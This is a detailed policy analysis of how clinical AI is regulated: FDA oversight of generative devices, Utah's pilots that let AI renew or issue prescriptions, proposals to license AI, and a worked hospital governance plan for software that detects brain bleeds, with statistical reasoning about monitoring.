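The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if its maker monitors it more closely once it is on the market. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

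Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports trading premarket evidence for postmarket monitoring. It argues that a premarket study examines one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted, and that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any sales.

The argument for relying on monitoring after release is strong for common failures and weak for rare, serious ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice and clinicians review 200 random conversations a month, they have about an 18% chance of seeing an example that month. They would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. A tool with a million conversations a month would give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them. Reviewers could find problems faster by concentrating on conversations about chest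 pain or suicide, and the FDA could limit the number of early users, as the UK's commission proposes.

The trade also depends on the FDA's power to enforce monitoring after sale. Lenz thinks that the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring may need new legal authority. If the agency accepted weaker evidence before sale and could not compel monitoring afterwards, patients would bear more risk and get nothing in return. Lenz adds that the FDA already has guidance allowing a similar trade for some devices but has been reluctant to use it.

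### Master files for foundation models

A master file would let a foundation model's developer send confidential information directly to the FDA. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups and a commitment to announce updates.

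The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. One supplier could support many applications with a single file, which would save work.

The weakness of a master file is that filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could create an incentive by preferring suppliers that file, but only if they had several suitable models to choose from. The file would also be confidential, so if it showed that a model often got children's doses wrong, the FDA's reviewers would know but the device maker might not. A master file doesn't stop a supplier from replacing its model either, so the device maker would still need a contract that covers changes.

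### Systems that act in several steps

Agentic systems plan and carry out a series of steps, often using other software. One might read a patient's record, detect a high potassium result, order a repeat test, book the appointment and message the patient. Some agentic work, including care coordination, may fall outside device law, but the law could cover a system that controls another medical device.

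Small errors accumulate over a series of steps. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of tasks will contain at least one error. The FDA would test whether an agent recognizes a tool's errors and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The agency asks whether agents need further oversight but does not suggest separate rules for them.

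### What the commenters want

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They disagree widely on the best approach.

Industry generally supports matching evidence to risk but worries about how the FDA would apply it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes in principle, but objects that neither makers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. With First Read, for example, one company could call the draft report information and another could call it a direction to act. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that the grid will become a new classification system without a change in the law, and that companies will design products to fall just below a boundary.

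The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have makers show how well a device performs specific tasks and where it fails. The practical difference is small, because the FDA would already choose tests to suit each device's intended use. But the objection to the word is reasonable, since patients could easily take "competent" to mean that the software can handle whatever they ask.

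Clinicians' groups want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are right about the model and its updates, but makers would still need hospitals' help to detect drift.

When the FDA sought comments in 2025 on monitoring AI devices in general, patient groups asked for more reporting after sale and device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even if their makers claim no medical purpose.

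Lawyers have concentrated on the FDA's authority. Some question its power over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States traditionally regulate the practice of medicine, so a federal test of clinical competence could conflict with their role. Covington raises a more basic problem, that the FDA does not explain when generative AI software counts as a device. Until it does, general-purpose chatbots may stay outside the framework.

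## AI that prescribes, and proposals to license it

While the FDA considers how to test software that does a clinician's work, Utah already lets a few companies offer it. State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by the legislature in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the relevant regulator agrees. Its earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for teenagers and a dental diagnosis tool, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Under its best-known agreement, a chatbot from the startup Doctronic renews patients' prescriptions.

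### The agreement with Doctronic

The state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026, but the 12-month term began in October 2025, when the parties signed the agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms.

To renew a prescription, a Utah resident creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It refers complex or doubtful cases to a physician, and it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4 per renewal,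 according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The original drug list had 192 entries, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin E, but no controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) added that the list excludes injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is not quite right, because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and the same memo gives kidney and thyroid tests as examples of results that can matter to a renewal.

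Physicians check the software's decisions in three phases:

| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | Physician's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, for every case |
| 3 | All later patients | Monthly, for 5% to 10% of renewals |

Doctronic must report every month how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report harm to patients, but only harm it learns of, and the agreement sets no deadline for urgent cases. If the company breaks its obligations and cannot fix the problem, the agreement ends and the state can enforce its ordinary rules again.

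These terms answer most of the six questions that separate a requirement from a principle, but the threshold is again missing. The agreement names measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no figure that Doctronic has to reach before physicians stop checking its decisions in advance.

### Who answers for a mistake

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline physicians for allowing their names to be used on the software's prescription renewals, provided the physicians have no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

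The waiver covers only enforcement by the state, so an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that arise from its work. But in its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In the May memo, the office proposed to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The office now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability, and requires them to insure against harm from the AI or to self-insure.

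Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. But insurance helps only if a court finds someone liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally would.

### The medical board's objection

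On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh judgment about dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also complained that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, and reminded the board that its role is advisory.

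The reply addressed the risk in April well, but not the risk in the later phases, when the software would act before any physician looked. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to that step.

The most serious clinical objection is that the software lacks relevant information about the patient. A pharmacist's comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the software cannot. Dispensing records show what a patient collected but, according to the state's memo, do not reliably show laboratory results, a new diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop the drug.

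The memo argues that many ordinary renewals are based on no more information. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from their own records, and covering doctors often approve queues of requests with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for medical records could exclude the people who would benefit most. But the memo also acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat.

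As a compromise, the office decided that Doctronic should urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and should ask those who decline why. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill, having them see a physician at about day 90 and keeping current laboratory values on file.

The controversy improved the pilot. The state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate, from the pilot and set up a working group with the board. It also changed the first phase to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can advance. Fortune had reported that rule in January as part of the company's rollout, but the signed agreement required only 250 patients in total.

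### The five-month results

In May, the state released results for the first five months. The table applies the percentages reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to a hypothetical 1,000 requests. The actual sample was small, according to the article.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
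| First physician wanted more information, second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found it appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| **AI sent the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals at first and 97% after the second review. The 91% figure is the better one to use because only disputed cases went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second reviewers had also checked the 655 approvals and questioned 5% of them, they would have found another 33 doubtful renewals.

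Doctronic's own physicians judged the cases, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the physician would both miss it and count as agreeing. The physicians may also have followed the software's answer, as clinicians did in the experiments on automation bias.

The patients also don't represent everyone who needs a refill. They chose to use a chatbot, could prove their identity online and wanted a drug on the list. In its memo, the state acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias. People who are confused about their medicines are probably underrepresented, and they are the most likely to give the software wrong answers.

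Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The lower figure in the pilot may be due more to a different task than to a worse product, but it shows why a company's results on one kind of visit are a poor guide to its results on another.

### What "no serious incidents" proves

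About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians were approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how safe the software is without a doctor's review.

Even a clean record for the software alone would prove less than it seems to. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

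(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives *p* ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious harm | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 (Phase 1 as first agreed) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2 as first agreed) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases in which it doesn't occur. Even a rate that low matters, because a tool that renewed a million prescriptions a year would seriously harm 100 people. If physicians checked 10% of renewals, as the agreement allows in Phase 3, they would need 300,000 renewals to check 30,000.

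The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm. A patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may never connect the two or tell Doctronic. If only half of such harms are detected, the number of cases needed doubles to 60,000.

Requiring 250 cases per drug group is an improvement, because a problem with blood thinners could otherwise go unnoticed among thousands of safe renewals of allergy pills. But the limit is still 1.2% for each group, which is tolerable for allergy pills and far too high for blood thinners.

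### The access argument

Supporters reply that the present system harms people too. The state's memo cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is linked to 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting the prescription. Those obstacles include the price of the drug, which a faster renewal does not change.

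The strength of the access argument depends on how many users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software causes one more serious harm per 10,000 renewals than a doctor would, and that a lapse in treatment seriously harms one patient in 500. If 5% of users would have lapsed, the software prevents 500 lapses per 10,000 renewals, and so prevents one harm for each one it causes. If 20% would have lapsed, it prevents four. If nearly all would have reached their own doctor a few days later, it does more harm than good.

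Nobody has measured that share. The office said at three months that it had no robust evidence because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Individuals had told it about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. The agreement calls for approval rates and satisfaction scores, but it would be more useful to ask each patient when their last supply ran out and what they would have done without the service.

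### From renewals to first prescriptions

A second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. In October, Utah added three more pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest, because its software diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription.

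The risk is modest. Nolla may treat only adults with non-severe acne, and only with medicines applied to the skin, and it excludes pregnant and breastfeeding patients. The software examines photographs of the face and chooses from treatments approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

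| Pilot | What the AI may do | Agreement required before physicians stop checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Over 98% of 250 requests |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe skin treatments | At least 95%, with no missed safety exclusions |

The Utah Department of Commerce published Legion's figures, which allow at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Doctronic's first-review agreement rate of 91% would mean about 22. The two companies may count disagreements differently, but a reader cannot tell from the state's documents why only one has a numerical target.

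In Nolla's first stage, one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but the state's FAQ requires two independent physicians. If agreement were 95% across those 100 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Nolla's emergency rule is better than Doctronic's. It requires a company in this type of pilot to report a severe injury within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

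Mello had warned in a JAMA Health Forum commentary about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's program has instead expanded through new agreements with new companies, which is safer. But it moved from renewals to diagnosis within a year, before publishing results from any phase without advance physician review.

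### Does the FDA have a say?

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's tool is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot, and whether federal law lets software prescribe.

Nolla's software looks like a device under the FDA's reading of the law, because it analyzes photographs for a medical purpose. Doctronic's case is less clear. While a physician reviews each recommendation, the company could argue that the software is decision support for a professional. That argument fails once the software sends prescriptions directly, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. The program could therefore become a device when the state moves it to Phase 2, with no change to its code.

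The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires prescriptions to come from a "practitioner licensed by law". Utah tries to meet this requirement by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription, even one that no physician has read. A 2025 House bill, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI count as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA had authorized it, which suggests its sponsor doubted that current law allows this.

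Utah says its pilots do not affect the FDA's authority, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permits. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That allows the companies to operate but does not protect them legally.

### Other states and federal preemption

Other states have mostly restricted clinical AI instead of waiving rules for it.

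- **California** has required since January 2025 that a licensed professional, and not software alone, decide when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. A second law, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed clinician is providing the care.
- **Texas** requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.
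- **Illinois** banned AI from making therapeutic decisions in August 2025, one of the first such laws, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. Licensed therapists may still use it for support such as scheduling.

The Texas rule is the easiest to obey but probably protects patients least, since a patient who learns that AI helped read a scan can do little about it. The Illinois ban is the clearest, but it also blocks therapy software that might work well for people who cannot find a therapist. Utah takes the opposite approach to the therapist shortage, though it still requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

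Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws generally. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a national standard that would override many of those laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Laws about who may practice medicine or therapy should be among the hardest to attack, because states have always regulated the professions.

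Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act is closer to Utah's model. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. But Utah's pilots run for 12 months at a time, so the state has to review the evidence before continuing them.

Companies fairly complain that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, and patients gain nothing when states word the same disclosure differently. But federal agencies review only a fraction of medical AI. If Congress blocked state laws without giving a federal agency authority over the rest, much of it would have no regulator.

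### Licensing an AI

Software that prescribes drugs fits badly into a system that authorizes products and licenses people. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed in 2025 to license such software, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensing plan in April 2026. According to TechTarget, Bressman argues that medicine adopted common standards "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners" and that AI working like a clinician needs them too.

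The proposals have five main elements. The last two columns apply them to a tool like Doctronic's.

| Element | What it would mean for prescribing software | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Passing unseen cases, including patients who should not get a renewal | Exam scores predict poorly how ordinary people fare with a chatbot |
| Supervised practice | Physicians approve every decision at first | A few hundred cases cannot reveal rare harms |
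| Limited scope | A fixed list of drugs and patients | Each expansion needs fresh evidence |
| Renewal | Retesting at set intervals | The model may change between tests |
| Federal office | One license valid nationwide | States now license clinicians, so Congress would have to act |

Utah already has rough versions of the second, third and fourth elements. A federal license would add independent exams and a common standard, so Legion and Doctronic would face the same threshold for the same task. It would also pool cases across states. If ten states each ran a pilot with 3,000 renewals, a national office would have the 30,000 that no single pilot could supply.

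Software differs from doctors in ways that weaken the analogy between them. A doctor who passes an exam can usually handle related problems that the exam left out, while software can answer hard questions correctly and then fail on an easy one phrased differently. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a model that mishandles a drug interaction will do so for every patient with that combination until someone notices. These differences are a reason to hold software to a higher standard than the average doctor, and to require a new test after every significant update instead of every few years.

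Discipline would also work differently, because the threat of losing a license and a livelihood deters doctors but not software. The penalty would have to fall on the company, and suspending the software's license would resemble a recall. The FDA is already considering tests of competence for generative AI, so the best argument for adding a licensing office is that it could supervise daily practice, where the FDA has little authority. Two federal offices testing the same software would waste money, so Congress would have to divide the work clearly.

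Licensing could also restrict access. Professions have often used licensing rules to keep out cheaper competitors, and doctors on a licensing board would be judging a product that could take some of their work. Industry influence is an equal danger, since companies would know far more about their models than the office examining them.

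## One tool governed from purchase to retirement

According to *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), US hospitals have no widely adopted procedures for using clinical AI safely. The specification below shows what such procedures could look like for software that flags bleeding in the brain. It is written for a hypothetical hospital that does 20,000 head scans a year, 5% of which show a bleed. The hospital's size, thresholds, deadlines and costs are invented, and figures from real studies or institutions are cited.

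If the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it will flag 900 of the year's 1,000 bleeds and wrongly flag 950 of the other 19,000 scans, so 49% of its alerts will be correct. These assumed rates are close to the pooled 89.9% and 95.1% that Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, calculated for commercial products. If specificity fell to 90%, the software would raise 1,900 false alerts and 32% of its alerts would be correct.

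### The problem and the owners

Before it talks to vendors, the hospital measures how long scans that show a bleed wait for a radiologist. The average is 50 minutes, and the hospital wants to cut that by at least 10 minutes. If the wait were already short, software that only reorders the queue could not help, and the project would end here. The hospital also checks whether paying for more radiologists at night would work better.

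The head of emergency radiology owns the use of the tool and decides whether it stays on. An IT specialist owns the software, including its versions and data connections. Joyce and colleagues recommend naming such a person even when a vendor supplies the tool. Each owner has a deputy, and if an owner leaves, the hospital names a replacement within a week. A committee whose members do not run the tool approves each step.

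### Choosing a product and writing the contract

FDA clearance does not show which product will work best on the hospital's own scans. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three FDA-cleared bleed detectors on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. Aidoc's found 90.3% of the bleeds, and two products whose makers asked to stay anonymous found 61.4% and 63.6%. At these rates, the best product would find 289 more bleeds a year than the worst at the hypothetical hospital.

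The study covers one hospital, and each vendor processed the scans itself. The hypothetical hospital therefore runs the competing products on 4,000 of its own past scans without giving the vendors the answers. It then negotiates a contract in which the vendor agrees to:

- supply the tool's result and version number for every scan;
- give 60 days' notice of an update and keep the old version available for 90 days afterwards;
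- report a serious fault found at any other customer within two working days;
- refund its fees for any period when the hospital suspends the tool for poor accuracy.

Few hospitals have a template for such terms. The Digital Medicine Society, which plans to publish procurement templates, describes long negotiations in which both sides define their expectations from scratch.

### The silent trial

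For three months the software scores every new head scan, but staff do not see the results. The hospital checks that every scan reaches the software and compares the results with the radiologists' reports. A second radiologist settles each disagreement. To find bleeds that both the software and the first radiologist missed, the hospital also looks at patients who return for another scan within a week.

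The trial covers about 5,000 scans and 250 bleeds. The tool goes live only if it meets both of these thresholds:

- **It flags at least 213 of the 250 bleeds (85%).** The 95% confidence interval then rules out a sensitivity below 80%. A tool whose true sensitivity is 90% has about a 99% chance of passing, and one at 80% has about a 2% chance.
- **At least 40% of its alerts are correct.** With 90% sensitivity, that takes a specificity of about 93%.

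A floor of 80% is acceptable only because a radiologist still reads every scan. Software that replaced the radiologist would need a much higher floor.

### Instructions for staff

Radiologists, emergency doctors and scanner staff get a one-page guide explaining that an unflagged scan may still be abnormal, and that nobody should start or withhold treatment because of an alert until a radiologist has read the images. Radiologists must read every unflagged emergency scan within 60 minutes, so that false alerts do not push a missed bleed to the back of the queue.

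The page also lists the tool's typical errors. Alhasan and colleagues found that commercial products detected 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but only 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which collect between the brain and its outer covering. The hospital replaces these figures with its own after the silent trial. Trainees in particular should not assume that an unflagged scan shows no bleed, because in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a study of 2,153 scans, the software found 84% of bleeds and the residents found 96.4%.

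### Monitoring and suspension

This tool is easier to monitor than a sepsis alert because every scan soon has a radiologist's report to check the tool's output against. The limits below are invented.

| Measure | How often | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the tool missed | Every 69 confirmed bleeds, about 25 days | 12 to 15 | Head of radiology investigates within five working days |
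| Bleeds the tool missed | Every 69 confirmed bleeds | 16 or more, or at least 12 twice in a row | IT owner turns alerts off the same day |
| Share of alerts that are correct | Monthly | Under 40% | Investigation, then suspension if it happens again the next month |
| Unflagged scans that wait over 60 minutes | Weekly | More than 5% | Head of radiology changes staffing or the queue |

The 69 cases and the limit of 12 misses come from the earlier calculation. That limit has a 4% false-alarm rate, which here means about one false alarm every two years. This is acceptable for starting an investigation but too frequent for automatic suspension. Sixteen or more misses would occur by chance in about one check in 1,000, but in about 90% of checks if the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 70%.

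A fall in specificity shows up sooner because the tool raises about 150 alerts a month. If specificity dropped to 90%, the share of alerts that are correct would almost certainly fall below 40% in the first full month.

When the alerts are off, the queue returns to its old order. Staff practice this switch once a year. Alerts resume only after the tool passes the go-live test again in silent mode.

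### Incidents, updates and retirement

The hospital adds an "AI involved" box to its ordinary incident form, an idea borrowed from Duke Health. Joyce and colleagues describe how a clinician with AI expertise joins Duke's review of each flagged event, alongside the tool's clinical and technical owners. At the hypothetical hospital, a report of serious harm reaches the committee within 24 hours and the vendor within two days. Suppose the software fails to flag a scan showing a bleed, the scan waits three hours, and the patient gets worse. The reviewers ask why the software missed the bleed and why nobody read the scan within the hour.

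The hospital tests each update on a private set of 250 scans with bleeds and 1,000 without. A new version must flag at least 213 of the bleeds and no more than 70 of the normal scans. Both limits are needed because an update can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a bleed detector whose developers aimed to miss fewer bleeds and accepted more false positives. The hospital replaces the test scans every year and never gives them to the vendor.

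After a year, the hospital checks whether scans with bleeds are waiting less. If waits have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the number of bleeds it needs in each period to detect a 10-minute improvement is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (40 ÷ 10)² ≈ 251

The silent trial has already supplied the first 250. The comparison could still mislead if the hospital hired more radiologists in the meantime, so the committee also looks at staffing.

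The hospital retires the tool if the wait has not fallen by 10 minutes, if the vendor stops supporting it, or if it has no owner for 30 days. The hospital then announces a retirement date, removes the alerts, ends the vendor's access to scans, and keeps the tool's past results for ten years in case a patient sues.

### The same tool at a small hospital

A hospital with 1,000 head scans a year and the same 5% rate sees 50 bleeds. It would need about 17 months to collect 69 of them, and five years to complete the silent trial. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the software several times.

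Twenty such hospitals using the same version would together collect 69 bleeds in 25 days. Pooling their cases is therefore the only practical way for them to monitor sensitivity. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that works this way. Joyce and colleagues report that it automatically collects results for certain AI tools from participating organizations, reports back to each of them, and can spot trends faster than a single hospital could.

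Each hospital should still do the checks it can do alone, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 50% at one of the 20 hospitals would lower the pooled figure only to 88%. For example, a drop in specificity from 95% to 90% would raise a small hospital's false alerts from about 12 to 24 a quarter, enough for staff to notice. The registry should also group results by scanner model, since a fault may affect only hospitals with the same equipment.

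### What Stanford and Duke do

Two university health systems have published processes that cover much of this specification. Stanford Health Care assesses whether a model is fair, useful and reliable (FURM). Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues describe the three stages of this assessment in *Standing on FURM ground* (2024). Staff first define the problem, simulate the benefit given how many patients clinicians have time to help, project the finances and interview people about ethical concerns. They then plan the installation and name the owners. Finally, they design a silent deployment and a live one, and plan how to monitor and eventually retire the model.

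Stanford advanced two of its first six candidates. It turned down a tool to screen for heart attacks in the emergency department because it would affect only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost. These findings are useful for deciding which projects to start, but Stanford had completed the later stages for only one of the six, so the article provides little evidence about whether the monitoring works. Stanford was still using FURM in January 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026).

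The process takes a lot of staff time. Stanford's team could complete one assessment stage a month, or 12 a year. If only a third of candidates advance past the first stage, each tool that reaches patients requires three first-stage assessments and one of each later stage, so the team could complete the process for only two or three tools a year, slightly below its goal of three to five.

Under Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, a committee and three subcommittees follow each model from development through use, and they were managing 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* reports that the number has since passed 100. The process has four phases, including a silent evaluation, according to *Strategies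 for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, and a model has to pass a checkpoint before it moves on. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists the evidence that reviewers may want, such as a fact sheet for users and a record of any change to the recommended alert threshold.

Both processes specify who acts and in what order, and leave the numerical limits to each project. That is sensible for an institution with dozens of different tools, but a hospital copying the process would still have to work out its own equivalents of the 213 bleeds and the 40%.

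Some hospitals exempt tools like this one. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, UW Health tests predictive models on its own data but does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and the model's performance is well known. The Stockholm results are a good reason to test cleared products too, despite the extra effort.

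### What it costs and who pays

Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one AI model into a hospital's workflow. The estimate does not cover years of monitoring. For the specification above, suppose a radiologist takes three minutes to review each of the year's 1,050 disagreements, each monthly report takes six hours, and testing each of two updates takes 20 hours. This work would take about 165 hours a year and cost about $25,000 at $150 an hour. At the small hospital, the reviews would take under three hours, but the reports and update tests would take just as long.

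| Cost per scan, without the license fee | 20,000 scans a year | 1,000 scans a year |
|---|---|---|
| Integration ($200,000 over five years) | $2 | $40 |
| Monitoring (invented hours and pay) | $1.23 | $17 |

Hospitals usually have to absorb these costs. Insurers pay nothing extra for most uses of AI and less than the full cost of the others, according to Angus and colleagues. AAMC's *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a letter from the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, says the return on investment is often unclear and describes the main ways Medicare pays.

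Medicare offers a temporary add-on payment for new technology used with hospital inpatients. The product must have reached the market within the past two to three years, offer a substantial clinical improvement and cost more than the usual payment covers. The add-on would not apply to a patient whom the emergency department scans and sends home. It also expires, while the cost of monitoring continues. Medicare can separately cover some software that clinicians use to assess patients, if the FDA has cleared or approved it and Medicare considers it reasonable and necessary. Neither route pays a hospital specifically for testing a tool.

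### Would this keep useful tools out of small hospitals?

A small hospital with no radiologist on site at night may have the longest waits and the most to gain from a bleed detector. If it had to meet this specification alone, it would probably not buy one. By Stanford's reasoning about the heart-attack tool, 50 bleeds a year would be too few to justify the expense even without a legal requirement. Its patients would then go without a working detector because of rules meant to protect them from faulty software.

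Testing is not the largest cost. In the table, integration costs the small hospital more than twice as much as monitoring, and the hospital would pay for integration even if it never tested anything. Some testing is also cheap. One year of archived scans contains about 50 bleeds, which is too few to tell 90% sensitivity from 85% but enough to expose a product that finds only 64% of them, as the two weaker products in Stockholm did.

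A shared regional center could do most of the rest by comparing products, running the silent trial at its larger hospitals, negotiating one contract and testing each update. If 20 small hospitals split the fixed work, monitoring would cost each about $1.23 a scan, the same as the large hospital pays. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes a Health AI Partnership program that gives technical assistance and peer learning to clinics serving poorer patients. The program offers advice rather than testing, and a center that did the tests would need steady funding.

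Joyce and colleagues suggest that Medicare could use its quality measures to reward hospitals for managing AI risks, and that lawmakers could protect hospitals from liability when they share safety information. That protection would make hospitals more willing to pool their results. Even with both changes, each small hospital would need someone on its own staff who knows the tool is running and has the authority to turn it off.
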